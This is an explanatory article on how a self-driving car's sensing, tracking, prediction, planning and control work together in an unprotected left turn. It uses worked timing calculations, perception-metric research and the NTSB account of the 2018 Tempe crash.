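# How a self-driving car's sub-systems work together to make a safe left turn across traffic

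## The left turn and the parts of the car that carry it out

In a self-driving car, an automated driving system (ADS) replaces the human driver. The ADS is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task. It consists of sub-systems, each with its own inputs, output and local goal. One finds the objects around the car, another picks a path and a speed, and another turns the wheels. Different teams, and often different companies, design and test these sub-systems separately, but the safety of people on the road depends on how the sub-systems work together.

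In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow or other signal phase to hold that traffic back, so it has to choose when to cross. (Where traffic keeps left, the equivalent is a right turn.) The manoeuvre takes a few seconds and needs nearly every sub-system in the car, which makes it useful for studying how they work together. They can also work together badly. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi stopped partway through such a turn in San Francisco, and an oncoming car hit it.

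### From approach to exit

Well before the intersection, the car moves into the correct lane, slows down and checks the signal. It then waits short of the conflict zone, the patch of road that both it and oncoming vehicles need to cross. Before turning, it needs a long enough gap, which is the time until the next oncoming vehicle reaches the conflict zone. While the car waits, the green light is running out, pedestrians may step into the crosswalk of the street it is about to enter, and a vehicle waiting to turn left from the opposite side may block the car's view of oncoming traffic. Once the car goes, it soon passes the commit point, the last moment at which it can still stop short of the conflict zone. It then completes the turn and straightens up in its new lane.

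*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) turns this sequence into a specification. The three work at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, and their taxonomy covers 21 driving behaviours on highways, on city streets and in freight hubs. The left turn may start when the signal permits it, the ADS has accepted a gap in oncoming traffic, and no pedestrian or cyclist is in the crosswalk on the car's path. It ends when the car is in the centre of the receiving lane and clear of the intersection. During the turn, one set of requirements limits speed and timing, and another limits the shape of the arc. The paper gives the minimum time to collision with the oncoming vehicle as a symbol without a value, but specifies that it rises in poor visibility.

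Shinde and colleagues rate the unprotected left turn as having the highest aggregate safety load of the 21 behaviours in their taxonomy. They divide safety into keeping a gap, avoiding collisions with road users who appear, and staying within the accelerations that the vehicle can handle, and the left turn requires all three at once. It also involves traffic law and the unwritten rules of courtesy. The rating is qualitative, with no crash rates or test scores behind it, and they describe the taxonomy as illustrative and incomplete. Their argument for the ranking is still reasonable: the turn uses steering and speed control together, so a failure in one can spread to the other.

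The human driver of the oncoming car also makes the turn harder, because that driver may hold speed or slow down to let the self-driving car through. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares planners on this problem in simulation. One baseline planner ended up in deadlock, with neither vehicle resolving who should go, and another waited for vehicles that would have yielded. The paper's own method, which uses small movements to test whether the other vehicle will cooperate, had no collisions and a 5% deadlock rate over 20 runs. With so few runs, the true collision rate could still be above one in ten.

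### The sub-systems, in the order in which information flows

Most designs pass information through a chain of stages. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The table below follows that order and ends with V2X radio, which exchanges messages with other vehicles and with equipment on or beside the road. V2X supplies information to the chain but is not one of its stages. Lidar, in the first row, is a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses.

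| Sub-system | Input | Output | Typical update rate | Local goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Light, laser returns, radar echoes | Images, 3D points, distances and closing speeds | Cameras 12–120 Hz, lidar 10–20 Hz, radar 100 Hz | Measure the scene accurately and far enough out |
| Fusion and tracking | Sensor data | One list of objects with position, size and velocity | 10 Hz | Miss no real object and report no false one |
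| Prediction | Tracked objects, map | Likely paths for the next few seconds | 10 Hz | Match what each road user then does |
| Planner | Objects, predicted paths, signals, map, the car's own motion | A path and a speed along it | 10 Hz | Make progress without collision or discomfort |
| Controller | Planned path and speed, the car's own motion | Steering, braking and drive commands | 33 Hz | Keep the car close to the plan |
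| Steering, brakes and drive | Commands | Wheel angle, braking force, drive torque | Depends on the vehicle | Deliver what the command asks for, quickly |
| V2X radio | Messages from vehicles and roadside units | Positions, speeds, signal timing | Up to 10 Hz | Deliver messages fresh and intact |

The rates from tracking to control come from Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*. Autoware is an open-source driving stack, and its developers observed these values in a tutorial run in 2023. These rates are not requirements, and a commercial robotaxi may well run faster. The sensor rates vary with the equipment. The radar figure comes from an older version of Apollo, the open-source stack from the Chinese company Baidu.

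The sensors complement one another. A camera can distinguish a red light from a green one, lidar measures the three-dimensional position of surfaces, and radar directly measures how fast something is approaching. They sample at different instants, though, and an oncoming car at 40 mph moves 1.8 m between lidar scans at 10 Hz.

To turn these samples into objects, detection software fits a box around each cluster of lidar points. Fusion matches each box with what the cameras found, and tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next to give each object a velocity. In parallel, localisation compares the lidar scan with a stored map to work out where the car is. Autoware sends the planner this position 50 times a second and the object predictions 10 times a second.

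All of this has to keep pace with the sensors. At 10 Hz, a frame that takes longer than 100 ms to process is lost. Pham and colleagues measured detection times in Apollo and Autoware and found that they rise with the number of detected objects, which is a problem at a busy intersection. When they altered recorded lidar scans to produce more detections, average detection time rose by as much as 11.5 ms and the share of dropped frames rose by 9%. The predicted paths of other vehicles also shifted significantly, even though the prediction software had not changed.

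The prediction system estimates where each tracked object will go from its past positions, heading and speed. The planner combines these predictions with other data to accept or reject a gap in traffic for the left turn. In Autoware's *Node diagram*, the planner uses the car's own position and motion, the detected objects, the state of the traffic signals, a grid of free and occupied space, and a lane-level map to produce a single trajectory.

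The controller keeps the car on the trajectory by comparing where the car is with where the plan puts it and correcting the difference. At the rates above, it does this about three times for every new plan. It sends commands to the steering, the brakes and the drive, which respond after a delay. In the default settings of *Simple Planning Simulator*, a tool from the Japanese Autoware developer TIER IV, the car starts to respond 0.1 s after an acceleration command and 0.24 s after a steering command.

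Some newer designs combine several stages into one learned model. Autoware 2.0, for instance, adds AI planning alongside its rule-based planner. The car still has to do the same physical jobs in the same amount of time.

### One budget of seconds and metres

A worked example shows how the parts depend on each other. A 5 m long car is stopped with its front bumper 5 m before a 7 m deep conflict zone. Its rear bumper leaves the zone once the car has travelled 5 + 7 + 5 = 17 m. From rest, at a constant acceleration *a*, a car covers a distance *d* in √(2*d*/*a*) seconds. At 2 m/s², it covers the 17 m in √17 s, or about 4.1 s.

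The gap the car needs also includes 0.5 s between the sensors capturing the scene and the car starting to move, and a margin of 1.5 s between the car leaving the zone and the oncoming vehicle arriving. This brings the total to 6.1 s. In that time, an oncoming vehicle covers about 68 m at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and about 110 m at 40 mph (17.9 m/s). If a vehicle at 40 mph is closer than 110 m when the sensors capture it, the car should wait.

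The margin is an assumption, but the delay has been measured on a full-size vehicle running Autoware. He and Shi (2025) put timestamps into the vehicle's software and report the results in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The software took an average of 522 ms to get from sensor data to a driving decision: 91 ms to prepare the sensor data, 31 ms for localisation, 281 ms for perception and 119 ms for planning. The total exceeded 789 ms one time in twenty, and the worst case was 1,418 ms. Passing messages between programs accounted for about 369 ms of the average. He and Shi estimate that a faster way of passing them would reduce the total to 290 ms, although they used it on the vehicle only for localisation.

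These figures leave out the response of the brakes and the drive after the decision, so 0.5 s is slightly too short for that vehicle. Some systems react faster. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports 277 ms for a student team's driverless racing car, which has a much simpler scene to interpret, and cites 600–700 ms as the typical reaction time of human drivers.

The example simplifies the turn in several ways:

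- The car accelerates at a constant rate from the first instant. In a real one, as Autoware's *Reducing start delays on real vehicles* explains, the brakes take time to release and the motor takes time to build up torque.
- The arc does not limit the car's speed. At constant acceleration the car leaves the zone at 8.2 m/s (18 mph), which is uncomfortably fast for a tight turn. Holding it to 6 m/s would add about 0.2 s.
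- There is one oncoming vehicle in one lane, in full view, and it neither brakes nor speeds up.
- The road is dry and level, and the crosswalk is empty.

Even so, the budget is good enough to show how much time each sub-system takes from the others. The next table changes one thing at a time and gives the loss, calculated from the example, in seconds and in metres of oncoming road.

| Sub-system | What changes | Time lost | At 25 mph | At 40 mph |
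|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and detection | One lidar frame drops out at 10 Hz | 0.1 s | 1.1 m | 1.8 m |
| Tracking | The oncoming vehicle is 10% faster than its track | 0.6 s | 7 m | 11 m |
| Prediction | The oncoming driver speeds up by 1 m/s² instead of holding speed | 0.8–1.1 s | 19 m | 19 m |
| All software up to the decision | Processing takes 0.79 s instead of 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 3 m | 5 m |
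| Controller and steering | The car runs wide and travels 1 m further | 0.1 s | 1.3 m | 2.1 m |
| Drive | The car starts 0.1 s late | 0.1 s | 1.1 m | 1.8 m |
| Drive | The car gains 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | 0.6 s | 7 m | 11 m |

Every row depends on the same 6.1 s, so a decision about one part changes what another part has to do. Softening the acceleration to 1.5 m/s² for passenger comfort adds 11 m to the sensor range needed on a 40 mph road, which is already more than 110 m. If the tracker takes five frames at 10 Hz to settle on a velocity, the oncoming vehicle covers another 9 m in the meantime, so detection has to begin at nearly 120 m even without the softer acceleration. A planner that has the car wait with its front bumper at the edge of the conflict zone, instead of 5 m back, saves 0.7 s. A V2X message can also help by reporting a vehicle that the sensors cannot yet see, although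 at 10 messages a second the latest one may be a tenth of a second old before any radio delay.

Small losses also add up. Suppose that processing takes 0.79 s, the drive responds 0.1 s late, the car is full and accelerates at only 1.5 m/s², and the oncoming vehicle is 10% faster than its tracked speed. The turning car then needs 5.65 s to clear the zone. The planner accepted a calculated gap of 6.1 s, but the oncoming vehicle arrives after 5.57 s, so the whole 1.5 s margin is gone and the rear of the car is still in the vehicle's path. Each deviation could be within the supplier's normal tolerance for that part, and testing any part alone would not reveal the problem. In practice the oncoming driver would probably brake, but a safe turn should not depend on that.

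### Routing around the turn

An operator can also avoid some of these turns. In *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, Li and Zardini (2026) calculate what this would cost a robotaxi service. Their model chooses the streets on which a fleet operates and the route of every trip to maximise profit, within limits on infrastructure spending and vehicle time. They ran it on Manhattan taxi records for May 2024, roughly 200,000 trips a day, and compared the results for each of the 31 days with and without a cap on the fleet's total number of left turns. In the calculation, the cap adds a cost to a route for each left turn, so the route search looks for detours that avoid these turns.

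With a tight cap, the fleet lost a significant share of its passengers and profit because too few acceptable routes remained. As the cap loosened, both recovered and then levelled off. An operator could therefore drop the least useful left turns and lose few passengers and little profit, but dropping most left turns would shrink the service.

The model probably overstates the burden of avoiding only the dangerous turns. Its street map has no data on signal phases, so Li and Zardini count every left turn as unprotected. Many Manhattan streets are one-way, and a left turn from a one-way street crosses no oncoming traffic. The model also uses the number of left turns as a stand-in for risk and contains no crash data, so it estimates the burden of avoiding these turns but not how many crashes that would prevent.

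## Sensing: giving the planner a picture it can rely on

A car turning left has to measure how far away the oncoming vehicle is and how fast it is approaching. Cameras do not measure distance directly, most lidars do not measure speed, and radar gives only a coarse outline of an object. Perception software therefore combines their data into a list of tracked objects, each with a position, a speed, a class such as car or pedestrian, and an estimate of how uncertain these values are. The planner works from this list, so if an oncoming vehicle is missing from it, the planner may steer the car into that vehicle's path.

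### From measurements to tracked objects

In the first step, detection, a neural network draws boxes around likely objects in each lidar scan or camera image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. The designers set the minimum score for keeping a box. Raising it removes more false objects but also drops more real ones.

Association then links the new boxes to objects that the car is already tracking. The tracker predicts where each object should be and pairs the boxes with these predictions so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. An unmatched box starts a new track. Mistakes at this step are serious because a new track has no history, and a tracker that receives only positions needs history to calculate speed.

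It does this by filtering. The simplest option is a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the next measurement and corrects its estimate by part of the prediction error. For the oncoming car, the filter stores the distance *d* to the conflict zone and the closing speed *v*, their respective variances *A* and *B*, and their covariance *C*, which describes how errors in distance and speed vary together. Every *T* seconds, a lidar scan gives a new distance *z* with variance *R*.

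| Quantity | Prediction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | *d*′ = *d* − *vT* | *d* = *d*′ + *G*(*z* − *d*′) |
| Speed | *v*′ = *v* | *v* = *v*′ + *H*(*z* − *d*′) |
| Variance of distance | *A*′ = *A* − 2*TC* + *T*²*B* | *A* = (1 − *G*)*A*′ |
| Covariance | *C*′ = *C* − *TB* | *C* = (1 − *G*)*C*′ |
| Variance of speed | *B*′ = *B* + *q* | *B* = *B*′ − *HC*′ |

The two gains, *G* = *A*′/(*A*′ + *R*) and *H* = *C*′/(*A*′ + *R*), set how far one measurement moves the estimate. The term *q* allows for the oncoming driver changing speed between scans.

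Suppose that lidar distances have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, scans arrive at 10 Hz and *q* is zero. After five scans, the filter estimates that the oncoming car is 110 m away and travelling at 17.0 m/s, although its true speed is 17.9 m/s (40 mph). *A* = 0.054, *B* = 0.9 and *C* = −0.18, which makes *G* = 0.52 and *H* = −1.43 for the next scan. The filter predicts a distance of 108.3 m, and the lidar measures 108.0 m. The car is closer than predicted, so it is probably also moving faster than estimated. The filter corrects the distance to 108.1 m and the speed to 17.4 m/s, which reduces the calculated arrival time from 6.4 s to 6.2 s.

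Speed errors matter far more here than distance errors. At 110 m, an error of 0.3 m changes the calculated arrival time by 0.02 s, but an error of 1 m/s changes it by about a third of a second. While the filter still estimates 17.0 m/s, the planner calculates a gap of 6.1 s when the gap is really 5.8 s. The 0.3 s difference uses up a fifth of the 1.5 s margin in the running example.

More scans reduce the random error in the speed estimate, whose standard deviation is 4.2 m/s after two scans, 0.95 m/s after five and 0.33 m/s after ten. But a long history makes the filter slow to respond to a change. If the oncoming driver is accelerating at 1 m/s², an estimate from ten equally weighted scans is 0.45 m/s too low. Raising *q* gives recent scans more weight but makes the speed estimate noisier. The planner also needs the variance, because the speed alone does not indicate whether the track contains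 two scans or twenty.

Fusion combines data from several sensors. A radar that measures closing speed to within 0.3 m/s achieves in one reading the precision that the lidar in this example needs ten scans to reach. The filter can use the radar reading as a second measurement with its own variance. Other designs merge lidar and camera data before detection. Either way, fusion helps less if something like heavy rain degrades several sensors at once.

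### Old positions and hidden vehicles

By the time the planner receives the list, the objects have moved. On the Autoware vehicle that He and Shi measured, preparing the sensor data and running perception took an average of 372 ms. A car at 40 mph travels 6.7 m in that time. The running example sets aside 0.5 s for delay, but an allowance like this covers only the delays engineers know about. Software timers, for example, don't measure the time the sensor itself takes. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026), which describes a roadside camera system, gives 30 ms for processing but allows up to 200 ms for a camera connected by USB.

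Perception results also keep ageing until new ones replace them. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that they can lag by up to twice the model's processing time. If perception takes 281 ms, as on He and Shi's vehicle, and handles one frame at a time, the planner can be using a car's position from 0.56 s ago. At 40 mph, the car travels 10 m in that time.

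The remedy is to record when each measurement was taken and move the object's estimated position forward by its speed multiplied by the delay, as the roadside system does. With a speed error of 0.95 m/s, this reduces the 6.7 m error to about 0.35 m, if the timestamps are right and the driver has not braked or sped up in the meantime. It therefore makes little sense to judge a car by its delay alone. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review, cites a limit of 90 ms for a control signal at 40 km/h, and He and Shi's vehicle took almost six times as long. But in the simulations of *Beyond Planning* (2026), driving scores collapsed when perception slowed to 5 Hz and the car held each command until the next result. They barely changed when a fast control path updated the commands in between.

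Lower-resolution images take less time to process, but they can lose small details. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that these details matter most at intersections, while coarse images are often enough for following a lane.

None of this helps with a car hidden behind a vehicle waiting to turn left from the opposite side. Suppose the waiting vehicle is 2 m wide and directly opposite, with its front 15 m from the self-driving car's sensor, and the centre of the oncoming lane is 3.5 m to the left. The line of sight past the vehicle's front corner is 1 m to the left at 15 m, so it reaches the centre of the lane at 15 × 3.5 = 52 m, and traffic beyond that point is hidden. A car at 40 mph covers 52 m in 2.9 s, less than half of the 6.1 s the turn needs.

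Creeping straight ahead makes this worse because the waiting vehicle fills more of the view. After 5 m, the view ends 35 m from the sensor. Moving half a metre to the left extends the view to 90 m.

A roof-mounted sensor may not solve the problem either. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses this turn for a car whose sensors cannot see over anything taller than 68 inches (1.73 m). Light pickup trucks alone make up about 20% of the US market, so tall vehicles would often block the view.

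To use an object list here, the planner must also know which parts of the road the sensors have checked. Where the view is blocked, one solution is to assume that a car may be coming out of the hidden area. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) tests this on a left turn across two lanes, with an opposing left-turner blocking the view. When the planner assumed hypothetical vehicles in the hidden area, the car approached cautiously. Without them, it slowed but did not plan to stop, faced more risk, and braked and accelerated more sharply. The cautious version arrived 3.8 s later than a version with full knowledge of the traffic. Sharing sensor data by radio could recover some of that time.

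### A good score with the wrong car missing

Developers usually score a detector by precision (the share of its detections that are real) and recall (the share of real objects it finds). The F1 score combines the two. If the detector finds nine of the ten vehicles at the intersection and makes no false detections, its F1 score is 0.95, whether the missing vehicle is parked or about to enter the conflict zone.

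In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93, but the paper's own safety score for the missed vehicle falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles get closer.

The rule for what counts as a correct detection is also a problem. A common rule requires the centre of the detected box to be within 2 m of the real object's centre. A box 2.1 m too far down the road therefore counts as a miss, although at 40 mph the error changes the arrival time by only 0.12 s. The same rule accepts a well-placed box with a speed 10% too low, which leaves the car 0.6 s less time for the left turn than it planned.

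### Scoring perception by what it does to the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to measure how much detection errors change the plan. They trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive over the next few seconds, given the map and the objects around it. They then ran it twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. Their metric, PKL, adds up the difference between the two predictions at each future moment:

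PKL = Σ *D*(*p*(position | true objects) ‖ *p*(position | detected objects))

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. PKL is zero if the detections are perfect.

They tested PKL on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. When they removed five vehicles from a scene, PKL was worse if the vehicles were close or fast, while the dataset's standard score hardly changed. The most harmful false detections were on the car's own likely path. One leading detector's worst scene contained a false object directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict that the car would stop. In the detector's best scene, the car was waiting at a light, and several falsely detected pedestrians made no difference.

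Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where the two metrics gave different answers. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. This is weak evidence about safety, because some workers' comments suggested that they had not understood the task. PKL also measures how much errors change the car's plan rather than how dangerous the change is, so a phantom object that stops the car for no reason can score as badly as a missed one that sends it into traffic.

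Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, separate the two and need no planner. For a phantom object, they calculate the braking that would avoid it in each frame:

*a* = (Δ*v*)² / 2(*r* − Δ*v* × *t*)

In this formula, Δ*v* is the closing speed, *r* is the distance and *t* is a reaction time of 0.3 s. Multiplying the average braking by the duration of the error gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One phantom object about 20 m ahead required no more than 1.6 m/s² of braking in any frame but lasted 19 s, so the car would have lost 7.2 m/s (16 mph). For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking the object would have required at any moment.

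Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. For cars in the nuScenes dataset, a system that fused lidar and cameras caused a total of 4,723 m/s of needless slowing, compared with 39,955 and 60,242 m/s for two lidar-only systems. But the fused system missed more cars, 3,865 compared with 3,554 and 3,252, and more braking in total would have been needed for the cars it missed. A passenger would prefer the fused system on a straight road, but in a left turn a miss is more dangerous than needless slowing. All three systems used the same minimum confidence score, which does not mean the same thing for each, so the ranking might change with other settings.

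These metrics need more work before they suit the left turn. They calculate braking along the car's current heading, and their check for possible collisions does not account for lanes. About 90% of the missed nuScenes cars with critical scores were off the self-driving car's path, typically by more than 20 m. Kaul and colleagues suggest adding a map, but the filter would have to use the planned route, because keeping only objects in the car's current lane would discard the oncoming traffic. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) has a similar gap. Its planning-aware score counts only objects that are not occluded, so it leaves out the car hidden behind the opposing left-turner.

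Which errors matter also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores of this kind are comparable only within one planner, and *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) illustrates this by testing two planners. Detector errors changed the safety result in 45 recorded situations for PDM-Closed, a planner that compares candidate paths, but in only 5 for IDM, a simple car-following rule. False objects caused most of the changes for PDM-Closed. When the test removed real objects without adding false ones, the number fell from 45 to 6. However, the test placed every false object on the road as stationary, and the planner's decisions did not affect what happened next.

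*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) lets the planner direct the detector. The method puts hypothetical objects into the scene to find where a real one would change the car's braking, and concentrates detection there. In 465 simulated drives, it led to fewer needless hard-braking events than any other perception set-up tested. There were two preventable collisions, compared with six when the detector processed the whole image at full resolution. These numbers are too small for a firm ranking. The test also covered only braking, and the steering ignored other road users.

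### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo XC90, and its automated driving system had been driving for about 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash from recorded data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), all the sensors were working. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when she was about 107 m away and the car was travelling at 44 mph.

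| Time to impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
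| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the class changed, the ADS discarded the object's tracking history and started again. It had the woman's successive positions but never used them to predict that she would cross the road. The NTSB gives no reason for discarding the history. That part of the system may have been designed to keep a misidentified object's movements from distorting the prediction made once the object was correctly identified.

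Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the ADS predicted paths partly from the usual goal of each class of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, which helps predict typical traffic accurately. But it assigned no goal to unknown objects, because their direction was also unknown, and the goals it could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing outside a crosswalk.

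With 1.2 s left, the ADS detected the danger, but a rule called action suppression delayed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 m. ATG had introduced the rule because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

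After the pause, the ADS would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It could decelerate at no more than 7 m/s² and change its deceleration at no more than 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 s to reach full braking, longer than the time left when it recognised the danger. Instead, it sounded an alert 0.2 s before impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Even without the pause, braking within the ADS's limits would have reduced the speed at impact by only about 8 mph.

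The Volvo's own emergency braking could have acted earlier, but it was switched off whenever the ADS drove because its radar used the same frequencies as ATG's and the brake module had no way to choose between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the system also avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed.

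That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. ATG had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months before the crash so that it could run more test vehicles. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS. Contributing factors included ATG's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

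ATG changed most of these choices before it returned to public roads in December 2018. The ADS now kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second pause, even if braking could only make a collision less severe. ATG moved its radar to another frequency, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and worked with Volvo on which system's brake command would take priority. In ATG's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact and stopped the car in time. ATG also reported that removing the pause had not caused more false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45 mph.

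## Predicting the oncoming driver and deciding when to go

Tracking gives the planner the oncoming car's current position and speed. But whether a left turn is safe depends on where that car will be several seconds later. Its driver may keep going, slow down or turn off before the conflict zone. The driver's choice is still uncertain when the planner has to decide whether to wait, creep forward or go.

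### The gap-acceptance rule

The simplest way to decide whether to go is to divide the oncoming vehicle's distance by its speed and turn if the result is above a threshold, which is 6.1 s in the running example.

Human drivers do not share a single threshold. Ragland, Arroyo and colleagues (2005), in *Gap acceptance for vehicles turning left across on-coming traffic*, filmed left turns at five intersections in the San Francisco Bay Area. They counted 1,573 gaps, of which 833 lasted 12 s or less. Drivers refused every gap under 3 s and accepted every gap over 12 s. In between, the share they accepted rose along a logistic curve:

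share accepted = 1 / (1 + 10^(*s*(*m* − *x*)))

Here *x* is the length of the gap, *m* is the length that drivers accept half the time, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. Across all five intersections, drivers accepted 15% of gaps of 4.1 s, 50% of gaps of 6.0 s and 85% of gaps of 8.6 s. The threshold in the running example is therefore close to the gap that human drivers accept half the time. The figures are approximate, because Ragland and colleagues rounded gaps down to whole seconds. They also counted a gap as refused when the driver was only waiting for a pedestrian, which makes drivers look more cautious than they were.

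Most of the 833 gaps were 4 s or shorter, so a car that requires a gap of at least 6.1 s will reject most of them and may wait through a whole green light in heavy traffic. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard US reference on how much traffic a road can carry, assumes that left-turning drivers will accept intervals between oncoming vehicles as short as 4.5 s. Ryus (2020) traces this value back to 1985 in *Gap Acceptance parameters (critical and follow-up headway)*. The manual uses the value to estimate how many cars can turn, so it is not evidence that 4.5 s is safe.

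The rule also assumes that the oncoming driver will hold a steady speed. An acceptable gap can become too short if the driver speeds up, and the self-driving car waits unnecessarily if the driver slows down to let it through.

### Several futures, each with a probability

Many prediction systems therefore give the planner several possible paths for each vehicle, with a probability for each. In *CogDrive* (2025), for example, each path represents a different intention. The probabilities change as new measurements arrive. If the oncoming driver will either yield or hold speed, Bayes' rule gives the probability of yielding after a measurement *z*:

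P(yield | *z*) = P(*z* | yield) P(yield) / [P(*z* | yield) P(yield) + P(*z* | hold) P(hold)]

Suppose the oncoming car is 73 m away and travelling at 40 mph, a gap of 4.1 s. Including the delay, the turning car needs 4.6 s to clear the conflict zone, so the two will collide if the oncoming driver holds speed. If that driver is just starting to brake at 2 m/s², the oncoming car will take 6.3 s to arrive, leaving a margin of 1.7 s.

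Before any braking is visible, the oncoming driver is predicted to be equally likely to yield or hold speed. After 0.8 s of braking, a speed estimate from the last ten lidar scans would have fallen by about 0.7 m/s. The estimate's random error has a standard deviation of 0.33 m/s. If the car measures exactly this drop and the errors are normally distributed, the measurement is about 9.5 times as likely from a braking driver as from one holding speed, which raises the probability of yielding from 50% to 90%.

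A planner that plans for only the most likely future would now go, although one such driver in ten would not yield. *CoPlanner* (2025) criticises combined prediction and planning systems that work this way because they have no fallback if that prediction is wrong, and their plans can flip back and forth. In an extreme case, one baseline in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) assumes that the oncoming car is certain to slow down, so it always turns at once.

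### The commit point

The car can start to move while the evidence is still coming in, but only until the commit point. In the running example, it starts 5 m before the conflict zone and accelerates at 2 m/s². After *t* seconds it has covered *t*² metres and is travelling at 2*t* m/s. Braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes (2*t*)² / (2 × 6) = *t*²/3 metres. To stop short of the zone, the car needs

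*t*² + *t*²/3 ≤ 5

which gives *t* ≤ 1.94 s. It must therefore begin braking within 1.9 s of starting. Because 0.5 s passes between a sensor reading and the car's response, the planner must decide on the basis of what the sensors capture by about 1.4 s. At that moment the car has moved only 2 m.

| Braking begins after | Speed at that moment | Where the front bumper stops | Time to clear the zone if the car keeps going |
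|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m/s | 3.7 m before the zone | 3.1 s |
| 1.9 s | 3.9 m/s | At the edge of the zone | 2.2 s |
| 2.5 s | 5.0 m/s | 3.3 m inside the zone | 1.6 s |
| 3.0 s | 6.0 m/s | At the far edge, with the rear still inside | 1.1 s |

If an oncoming driver does not yield, the car should brake if it has not reached the commit point and usually keep going if it has. A car that brakes at 2.5 s stops in the oncoming vehicle's path, as the Cruise robotaxi did in June 2022, while a car that keeps accelerating clears the zone 1.6 s later. Accelerating harder from that point, at 3 m/s², would save only 0.14 s, so the car can do little to correct a bad decision. The car also needs a clear exit to keep going, so the planner has to check the crosswalk on the far side before it commits.

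A car that waits at the edge of the zone to save 0.7 s passes its commit point as soon as it moves.

### Waiting, creeping or going

The car must choose an action without knowing what the other driver intends. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends on the current state and the action, but the planner can observe only part of the state. In *Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Shu, Yu and colleagues (2020) model a left turn at an intersection without signals as follows.

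| Element | In the left turn |
|---|---|
| State | Each vehicle's distance along its path, speed and route; the oncoming vehicle's route (left, right or straight) is hidden |
| Observation | The oncoming vehicle's position and speed, without sensor noise |
| Action | An acceleration from −4 to 4 m/s² in steps of 1, and whether to begin the sharp part of the turn |
| Reward | 4,000,000 for reaching the goal, −4,000,000 for coming too close to another vehicle, −30,000 for reversing, and smaller terms for speed and progress |

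Because it cannot observe the route, the planner keeps a belief *b*, which is a probability for each possible route. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value:

*Q*(*b*, *a*) = *R*(*b*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′)

*R*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward. The sum runs over every possible next observation *o*. *b*′ is the belief after that observation, and *V*(*b*′) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

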